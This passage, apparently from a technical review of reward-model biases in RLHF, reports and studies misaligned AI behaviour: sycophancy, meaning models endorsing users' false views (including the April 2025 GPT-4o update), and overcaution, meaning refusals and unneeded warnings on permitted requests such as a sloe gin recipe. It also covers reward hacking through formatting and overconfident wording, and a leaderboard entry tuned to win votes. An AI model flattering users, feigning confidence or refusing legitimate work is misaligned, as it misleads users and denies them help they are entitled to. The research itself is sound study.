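In April 2025, a model tuned for human preference provided a harder test of the correction. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the open model Llama 4 Maverick but cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta released. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the developer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

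Arena responded on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what Arena expected of model providers (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the released version to the leaderboard. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by AiNews, called the experimental version "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

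The released version ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. With style control, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports. That is a drop of three places, compared with a gap of 30 places between the two versions before style control.

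Leaderboard rank is a crude measure of the gap, because a few points of score can separate many models in the middle and few at the top. A fair comparison would also need the released version's style-controlled score. But length, headers, lists and bold text evidently don't explain most of the experimental version's advantage. The rest could come from more useful answers, or from habits that these four features don't capture.

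Tone is one such habit. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also from April 2025, added emoji counts and a rating of each answer's tone to the regression. Very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029, about the same as headers, and negative answers had −0.043. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so voters were close to indifferent to them. The experimental Maverick dropped in rank when the regression controlled for style, tone and emojis together.

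The released Maverick did well on benchmarks despite its low place with voters. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th on an index of benchmark results, out of the 101 models tracked at its release. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so the places can't be compared directly, but tuning for votes probably accounts for some of the difference between the versions.

Arena has since changed its rules and its statistics. It admits only models that are generally available to the public, according to the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in October 2026. Readers who don't change the settings therefore see scores adjusted for the estimated effect of length and formatting.

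Arena doesn't correct every leaderboard in the same way. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to an uncorrected default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases unrelated to style. In contests started from within an ordinary chat, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if their developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation.

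### Whether readers want the structure

A preference for formatting can be reasonable, because numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph and a bold heading helps a reader find the relevant part of a long answer. Scale AI found strong preferences for length and formatting among people using chat models in a natural setting. LMArena lists formatting and tone alongside helpfulness as components of human preference. On this view, a policy that learns to use lists has learned something users want. Formatting is then a mediator, as length can be, and style control removes part of a real improvement.

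In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two models were asked for five countries beginning with S. One wrote a numbered list, and the other put the names on one line, separated by commas. The judge preferred the list, as many readers might. In another example, the prompt asked for the category of a news headline. Both models answered only "Arts & Culture", and the judge preferred the answer in bold, although bold type probably doesn't help a reader when the whole answer is three words long.

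Formatting can also outweigh content. In two further examples, GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then switched to A after A was reformatted. One question asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers were correct, and GPT-4 at first preferred B, which Zhang and colleagues describe as slightly more rigorous. Adding bold text to A reversed the choice. The other example is weaker evidence because the reformatted answer also omits one sentence of the original. Two chosen examples also can't show how often such reversals happen.

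The matched pairs and Arena votes suggest that GPT-4 overvalues some formatting relative to people. GPT-4 preferred the answer with emojis in 87% of matched pairs, while Arena voters were nearly indifferent to emojis. It preferred bold text in 89.5% of matched pairs, but in Arena's regression, even a three-unit difference in bold text would raise an evenly matched model's chance of winning only to 51%. The gap is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Arena voters chose between answers that also differed in content, which makes the effect of formatting harder to detect. A policy trained on GPT-4's preferences could gain reward by adding emojis and bold text that people would hardly value.

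Agreement with human raters doesn't show that a reward gain reflects better quality either, because people can also reward the wrong things. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. If the true reward includes accuracy, a human vote only approximates it.

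Retraining a reward model to remove its preference for bold text and lists shows whether it can still recognise good answers without that preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the recorded choices from the sum of two outputs. They penalised any correlation between the first output and the amount of bold text or lists, and encouraged such a correlation in the second. Because bold text is rare, they skipped this step for batches that contained none. They then used the first output as the reward.

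The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, accuracy changed by no more than about 1.5 points in three categories and rose from 85.1% to 89.7% in reasoning. Deleting every training pair with formatted answers also removed the preference, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories.

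The reward model could therefore judge the rest of an answer without favouring formatting. But to keep formatting from influencing the result, the researchers had removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer used bold text or lists. Those were the pairs that could have shown whether formatting made an answer better.

Researchers could test the effect of formatting directly by showing people the same answer with and without it, then measuring how quickly and accurately they find what they need and which version they prefer. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of length and formatting in 2024, but LMArena's 2025 analysis of tone was still observational. Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, uses some more direct measures of usefulness, such as whether users download the resulting file or ask for another attempt. If structure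 helps readers, formatted answers should lead to fewer repeated requests as well as more votes.

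## Agreement with the user

A policy can add a list or a bold heading to almost any answer, but it can agree with the user only if the user has expressed a view. If the view is right, agreeing is part of a good answer. Sycophancy means endorsing a view the user has stated or implied when it is wrong, such as confirming a mistaken calculation. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the probability that a policy endorses the user's view, averaged over prompts in which the view is false. Errors that a model would make without any hint from the user don't count.

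Most later work starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a text more if the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users asked whether it was sure of its answer. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

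### Agreement in human preferences

The developers of all five assistants had used human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a set of human comparisons collected by Anthropic. For each of 23 features, such as truthfulness or politeness, GPT-4 decided which answer in a pair had more of it. A feature φ_i is +1 if answer A has more, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal. The researchers then fitted

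P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

which is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features in place of a learned reward. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (about 72%).

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the features that best predicted annotators' choices. An authoritative tone sometimes predicted them better when the researchers left out part of the data or one of the other features. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

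No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A 56% chance corresponds to a reward lead of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points, so four such features favoring the same response would raise its chance to 72%. This evidence suggests that the preferences in hh-rlhf are fairly broad, and that agreement with the user has one of the larger effects, though all of them are modest.

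Agreement's share of a reward gain depends on both its weight and how much agreement varies among the base policy's answers. Not all of the weight reflects sycophancy, because GPT-4 was asked to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe could count as a match.

### Optimising against a preference model

Sharma and colleagues next optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. For each prompt, they drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the selected answers followed users' wrong suggestions less often. The selected answers also repeated users' mistakes less often in a test where users attributed famous poems to the wrong poet.

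Training Claude 2 itself with reinforcement learning against the same reward model had a different effect. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their tastes. An older assistant with 52 billion parameters and its own reward model became more likely to tailor its feedback and defer to wrong suggestions, but showed no clear trend in repeating users' mistakes.

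One reward model thus made the same kind of sycophancy rarer in one experiment and more common in another. This can happen because the direction of the change depends on how agreement and reward covary among the starting policy's answers, and the two experiments had different starting policies and prompts. Sharma and colleagues also note that the models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. If the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, training should have removed it, but it did not.

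To see whether the reward model could do better, the researchers added a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Best-of-n sampling with this modified input consistently selected less sycophantic answers. The reward model could therefore distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones to some extent, but it gave truthfulness less weight without the request.

A further test compared persuasive answers endorsing 266 common misconceptions with truthful answers. The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the correction came without an explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of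 the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers then used best-of-4,096 sampling on a model instructed to be sycophantic. For about three quarters of the hardest misconceptions, at least one sample was truthful, but the Claude 2 reward model picked a truthful answer for only about a quarter.

### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

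Shapira and colleagues worked out when annotators' choices will produce a reward that favours agreement. For a prompt with a false view, let y₁ be an answer that endorses it and y₀ one that corrects it, both drawn from the base policy. Their measure of labeller bias is the average log-odds that annotators choose the endorsement:

B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ over y₀ | x) / P(y₀ over y₁ | x))].

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators exactly, each log-odds equals the difference between the two answers' rewards. B(x) is then the mean reward of endorsing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones, called the reward gap. Weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic on prompt x if the gap is positive and less so if it is negative.

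Annotators can choose endorsements more often than not and still produce a negative gap, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Endorsements win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly higher on average for corrections.

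Real choices may not fit Bradley–Terry. For that case, Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is at least

B(x) − ε/(δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often endorsements beat corrections, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 0.02 and probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the subtracted term is 0.22. The gap is then certain to be positive if annotators' bias exceeds what a steady win rate of about 55.5% would produce. Below that level the bias might not carry over. The researchers give an example with four possible answers in which the bias is 0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

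Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour answers that endorse the user's belief. An annotator may like a supportive answer without sharing the belief, or may share the mistaken belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. The second reason applies most strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They therefore conjecture, but do not test, that such data produce more sycophantic policies than data judged by someone else.

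### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model's answer.

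Best-of-n sampling made endorsement more common on prompts where the gap was positive and less common where it was negative, even though the researchers had measured the gap on a different model's answers. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised counterpart across all prompts combined.

These opposite movements can nearly cancel out in an average over prompts. Suppose a base policy endorses false views 40% of the time on every prompt. Optimisation raises this rate to 60% on the 35% of prompts with a positive gap and lowers it to 30% on the rest. The overall rate rises only to 40.5%.

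Better factual knowledge before RLHF gives some protection against a biased reward, because it leaves optimisation fewer endorsements to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false view, where

λ(x) = max{0, (1/t) · log(m₁/m₀)}.

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(t·r) over the base policy's endorsing and correcting answers. The penalty makes the two averages equal, so tilting no longer moves probability from corrections to endorsements. Suppose half of the base policy's answers endorse a false view and score 1, the other half correct it and score 0, and t = 1. Ordinary optimisation raises endorsement to 73%, while a penalty of 1 keeps it at 50%. Of the policies that endorse the view no more often than the base policy, the penalised policy is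 the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy.

The researchers proved this result but did not train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Training with the penalty would require an endorsement detector and a way to tell when the user is wrong, since penalising all agreement would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. A policy might also learn to endorse views in ways the detector misses. The penalty only prevents endorsement from increasing, so a base policy that endorses half of all false views would continue to do so.

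### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public problem for OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The release began on 24 April 2025 and reached all users the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

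In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

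A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.5 points for endorsing a false view, user ratings add 1 point, and nothing else in the reward is related to agreement. If ratings have 20% of the weight, endorsing the view lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. If they have 40%, endorsing it raises the total by 0.1. At t = 5, a base policy that endorses such views half the time would end up endorsing 27% of them under the first weighting and 62% under the second.

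OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. The A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they were a poor check on a model that had just been trained on such ratings. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

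This episode is good evidence that a change in reward signals can make a deployed model noticeably more sycophantic. It is little help in estimating how much of the reward gain came from agreement, because OpenAI published neither the rewards nor their weights. A noticeable change in behaviour may add very little reward. In the example above, the rise from 50% to 62% endorsement adds only about 0.01 points to the mean reward on the affected prompts. The rollback doesn't isolate the effect of the user ratings either, since it also reversed the changes to memory and data.

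### Agreement before and after preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests more systematically Sharma and colleagues' remark that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning. It measures sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The table shows the sycophancy rate, in percent, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training with DPO or a variant of it.

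| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Echoing the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the mean change was +0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on the second and third tests, raising the rates by 8 to 35 points. It lowered the rate on the first test, the only one of the three in which the user is always wrong.

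In OLMo 3, the largest later increase came after preference training, when the rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. These rewards don't depend on whether anyone likes the answer, so a preference for agreeable answers can't directly explain the increase.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers caution that this does not establish cause.

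These results suggest that agreement contributed little to these models' gains from preference training. Even if endorsing the user's view earned a full point of reward, a 4.2-percentage-point rise in agreement would add only 0.04 points to the mean reward. But DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no reward-model gain to divide among features, and the averages may hide opposite changes on different prompts. Results from three open models also don't rule out a larger effect in other models, such as the one Shapira and colleagues saw in their PPO policy.

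Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether an AI judge could introduce the bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using another model to grade its answers for values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, policies graded by rubrics that emphasised these values endorsed users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than policies graded by rubrics that played them down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause sycophancy. With randomly chosen values, the same contrast sometimes increased inappropriate endorsement and sometimes reduced it.

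They found a larger effect without any training. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Some of the sycophancy users encounter therefore depends on the information the model is given about them. A comparison of rewards before and after RLHF would not detect this unless the test prompts included such profiles.

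### Gains concentrated in certain prompts

So far, a concentrated gain has meant one that comes mostly from a few features. A gain can also be concentrated in a small fraction of prompts. Similarly, a single feature's contribution can be spread across many prompts or limited to a few. Length can raise the reward on almost any prompt, but sycophancy can raise it only on prompts that contain a false view.

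Agreement with the user can supply most of the reward gain on prompts where the user is wrong but little of the gain overall. Suppose 5% of prompts state a false view, and agreement supplies 60% of the gain on those prompts and none elsewhere. If the gain is equally large on all prompts, agreement supplies 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, of the total. Its share is larger if prompts with false views gain more reward than the others.

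| Gain on false-view prompts relative to others | Their share of the total gain | Agreement's overall share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 3% |
| 3 times as large | 14% | 8% |
| 10 times as large | 34% | 21% |

Averaging the percentages without weighting each prompt by its gain would give 3% in every row.

Human preferences for agreement seem to vary a lot between prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated the user's claims. For each dataset, they took the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating and subtracted the percentage in which it was less validating. The overall margin was 10.6 points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. The margins for particular kinds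 of claim vary more.

| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims, where agreeing is usually correct. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. Agreement would then be a useful feature on some prompts and an exploited one on others, even if the reward model scored it the same way on both.

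The last row gives some support to Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about who judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, while hh-rlhf's annotators were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. But the datasets differ in other ways, and for contested factual claims the margin was slightly larger in hh-rlhf (9.8 points versus 7.8).

A random sample of prompts can easily miss a contribution concentrated in so few of them. If 5% of prompts state a false view, a test with 500 prompts contains about 25 of them. Suppose RLHF raises the rate at which the model endorses these views from 40% to 60%. With one answer per prompt from each model, the difference has a standard error of about 14 points, so a 20-point increase would usually not be statistically significant. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing many prompts with false views, as Sharma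 and colleagues did. To estimate what share of the total reward gain comes from endorsing false views, they would also need to know how common such prompts are in training and how much reward the policy gains on all the others.

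## Hedging and expressed confidence

Hedging can mean at least three habits. A model can state uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" when asked for the capital of Mauritania. It can add warnings or decline to give a recipe when asked how to make sloe gin. It can also write vaguely, for example by answering a question about a houseplant's yellowing leaves with a mention of water, light, soil and pests but no suggestion of which to check. These habits can occur separately, so a vague answer can still sound entirely confident. The evidence on how they affect reward also differs, so a result for one does not carry over to the others.

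### Stated uncertainty

Fein and colleagues gave five reward models the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". By their standard, a good reward model should prefer the direct wording if the answer is right and the uncertain wording if it is wrong. All five significantly preferred the direct wording for wrong answers. Adding the uncertain wording to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at picking them over incorrect ones by an average of 22.6%.

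Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had run a different test on one of the five, OpenAssistant's older DeBERTa-based reward model. They asked for the capitals of various countries and had the model score opening phrases that chat models often use. Plain openings averaged 4.03 points, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. The model therefore penalised uncertainty but did not reward claims of certainty. The responses were only openings such as "I think it's", so correctness could not affect the scores, but awkward or longer phrasing may explain some of the difference.

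The preference data behind this reward model show the same tendency, but only slightly. Zhou and colleagues found uncertain phrases in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Confident phrases were also a little more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose uncertain texts 8% less often than confident ones. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

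A reward model may learn this penalty because uncertain wording predicts errors. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confidently worded answers were correct, compared with 32% of the uncertain ones. A reward model that can't check the facts can therefore improve its predictions by scoring uncertain answers lower. But a policy can then gain reward by deleting "I'm not sure" without correcting the mistake, which makes the answer worse because the reader loses a useful warning.

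Zhou and colleagues also tested how such warnings affect readers. They showed 25 people the openings of an AI's answers to difficult questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on the answer 89% of the time when the opening was confident, 86% when it was plain and 10% when it was uncertain. Removing a hedge therefore increases reliance almost as much as replacing it with a claim of certainty.

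In a further experiment, overconfidence did more lasting damage than underconfidence. During the first 20 of 50 rounds, one group saw the AI give five confident wrong answers, while another saw it give five correct answers with uncertain wording. In the later rounds, when the AI's wording matched its accuracy again, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second group 98%.

### Confidence ratings before and after PPO

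A model can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and added an instruction to finish with a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They compared how reward models scored two copies of the same answer, one with a random rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a random rating from 0 to 3. Every reward model they tested favoured high ratings, though to different degrees, and the effect was weaker without the instruction explaining the scale. In their main tests, the preference held even for answers that RewardBench lists as the worse of a pair.

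Some newer reward models favor confident wording somewhat more on questions they judge correctly. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then measured how this label correlated with whether the model had originally picked out the correct answer. Among the five models, the correlation was highest, at 0.35, for a Llama-based Skywork model from 2025 and close to zero for the DeBERTa model.

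Leng and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and report that it made calibration worse. Their results for Llama3-8B are more mixed. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell in nine of twelve comparisons, mainly because accuracy rose.

The reported figures make it possible to separate the change in confidence from the change in accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. If it is underconfident at some levels, this sum is an upper limit. By this calculation, PPO raised Llama's stated confidence in all twelve comparisons, but only from about 94% to 95% on average.

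Two other training runs help explain why the increase was so small. The prompts in the standard PPO run did not include the instruction to give a confidence rating. Leng and colleagues added it to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and trained again, once with the same reward model and once with a version recalibrated to prefer high ratings on better answers and low ratings on worse ones. The table gives the calculated confidence, averaged over six datasets on which the model answered without explaining its reasoning, and the scores on two chat benchmarks.

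| Llama3-8B policy | Mean stated confidence | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 94% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Standard PPO | 95% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO with ratings requested | 99.7% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO with ratings requested, recalibrated reward model | 92% | 8.05 | 14.1 |

The reward model's preference for high confidence pushed the policy's confidence ratings almost to the maximum when the policy had to give them during training, but had little effect otherwise. This fits the covariance identity, since optimisation can only select among ratings that the policy produces.

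Removing the preference did not lower Llama's chat scores, so Llama's improvement on these benchmarks probably did not depend on that preference. The results for Mistral-7B are less clear. When confidence ratings were requested, recalibration raised its MT-Bench score from 7.83 to 7.95 but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 11.7 to 9.9. The benchmarks measure judged quality, not reward, and their prompts don't normally ask for confidence ratings.

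### Assertive wording

An answer can sound confident without giving a confidence rating or using a phrase such as "I'm certain". In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects human annotators. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Some crowdworkers rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, and others marked errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the examples for each type of error themselves.

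Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without a tone instruction, although the researchers had found fewer errors in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A reward model trained on such judgements could learn to reward an assertive tone even if every annotator was trying to reward accuracy.

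Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The square of this, 46%, is not an estimate of assertiveness's share of a reward gain. The instructions deliberately made tone vary more than it normally would, and the correlation combines answers to different prompts from different models. The correlation also doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality ratings, since better answers may sound more assertive.

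Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. At the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was trained on preference scores but not with RLHF. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to RLHF. Zhou and colleagues compared more similar models, all from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The RLHF version used more confident phrases than uncertain ones, while the base and supervised versions used more uncertain ones. But these versions came from successive releases, not from a controlled experiment.

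### Caveats and refusals

Human raters penalise refusals heavily. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers check 900 texts for ten types of error, then used a regression on those errors to predict separate ratings of overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted rating more than any other error, and considerably more than a factual mistake. A reward model trained on ratings like these would probably score refusals low too, and might score a wrong answer higher than a refusal.

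The instruction to write cautiously also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the low quality ratings of cautious answers may partly reflect refusals rather than tone. The researchers excluded refusals when they compared error rates, so refusals do not affect their finding about missed factual errors.

Preference data about safety can have the opposite effect, as Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness reward model suggests. RLHF could therefore make a policy more or less likely to refuse, depending on which comparisons its reward model was trained on.

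One model can also be both assertive and cautious. When asked for a sloe gin recipe without instructions about tone, Command gave one, while Llama 2 Chat warned that making it might be illegal and suggested that safe alternatives were on sale. When told to sound authoritative, Llama 2 Chat began a recipe in a cheerful tone. A count of confident phrases would miss this difference because the main change was in whether the model answered. The example does not show how often this happens, and a warning unnecessary for sloe gin might be essential in an answer about medication.

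### Vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studies biases in preference models, treats vagueness as breadth without depth. A language model rewrites an answer to mention a wider range of related points without explaining them in enough detail. Following a separate instruction, it also writes a concrete version of about the same length that develops the most relevant point.

Matching the lengths matters because an overview that mentions more topics tends to be longer. With lengths matched, a higher reward for the vague version reflects its breadth or a side effect of the rewriting, not its word count. Calling this preference a bias also requires human judgements of the same pairs. Someone new to gardening may want an overview of what can go wrong with a houseplant, while someone with one dying plant probably wants to know what to do first.

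The penalty for stated uncertainty is no reason to expect one for vagueness. The GPT-4 judge in Hu and colleagues' experiment penalized broad padding, but that padding was off topic. A vague overview stays on topic and can look thorough.

A reward model that penalises uncertainty may make a policy's answers vaguer, because making fewer specific claims avoids both "I'm not sure" and mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' cautious answers show that saying less can reduce factual errors. A study that counted only hedging phrases would record this shift as an increase in confidence, even though the answers made fewer specific claims. Counting those claims as well would reveal the change.

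### How much reward hedging could account for

None of these studies measures what share of a reward gain comes from hedging or confidence. Tests with matched answers show how strongly a reward model favours either style, but not how much RLHF changes the trained model's use of it.

How often the base policy hedges limits how much reward it can gain by removing hedges. Suppose 5% of its answers contain hedges, roughly the rate in the preference data, and removing the hedge raises an answer's score by one standard deviation. Removing all of them would raise the mean score by only 0.05 standard deviations, so this could account for at most about 5% of a gain as large as the gain from best-of-4 sampling. If 40% of answers contained hedges, as might happen on a set of hard factual questions, the limit would be 39%.

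Assertive tone could account for a larger share of the reward gain, because a policy can change the tone of almost any answer. Estimating that share would require pairs of answers that make the same claims in different tones, and a measure of tone before and after training.

Wang, Du and colleagues deleted eight habits, including disclaimers, from their policies' answers. By their figures, at most about a fifth of the total reward gain was both explained by the eight habits and unmatched by gold reward. The part due to disclaimers alone was presumably smaller.

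A reward model's preference may also leave the policy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy against one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues found to prefer direct wording. The policy's expressed confidence stayed at the base policy's level unless they penalised length.

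## Decomposing preference data and a tuned model into features

Every feature examined so far is one that a researcher had already thought of. Such studies can measure length or flattery well, but they can't find a habit that nobody has named. A sparse autoencoder finds features first, and researchers name them afterward. Sparse autoencoders have been applied to the preference data that reward models learn from and to a model's internal activations during preference tuning.

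### Finding features before naming them

Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets in this way. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and subtracted one embedding from the other. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four per pair. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of some property and negative if answer B has more.

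At this stage the features are only numbered. To name one, the researchers showed a language model five pairs with large values of the feature and asked it to describe how the answers in each pair differed. A second language model then read 300 other pairs and marked which answer fitted the description better. The researchers kept a feature only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values, and about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed.

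Only the last step uses the annotators' choices. For each feature, a logistic regression uses the feature's value and the difference in word count to predict which answer the annotators preferred. Word count is included so that a feature doesn't appear predictive merely because it accompanies longer answers.

The first steps already show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair use bullet points, the choices can't show whether people like bullet points. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model that had to write four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

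### The leading preferences in each dataset

Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting predicted choices across datasets. Most other features were specific to one dataset. The table gives some of the larger effects as percentage-point changes in win rate for responses of equal length.

| Dataset | Features and their effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refusing the request (−31), headings, lists and bold text (+19) |
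| hh-rlhf | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14), helping with violent or illegal requests (−14), giving advice without asking a clarifying question (+7) |
| PRISM | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14), neutral and formal tone (+9), asserting definite opinions (−8) |
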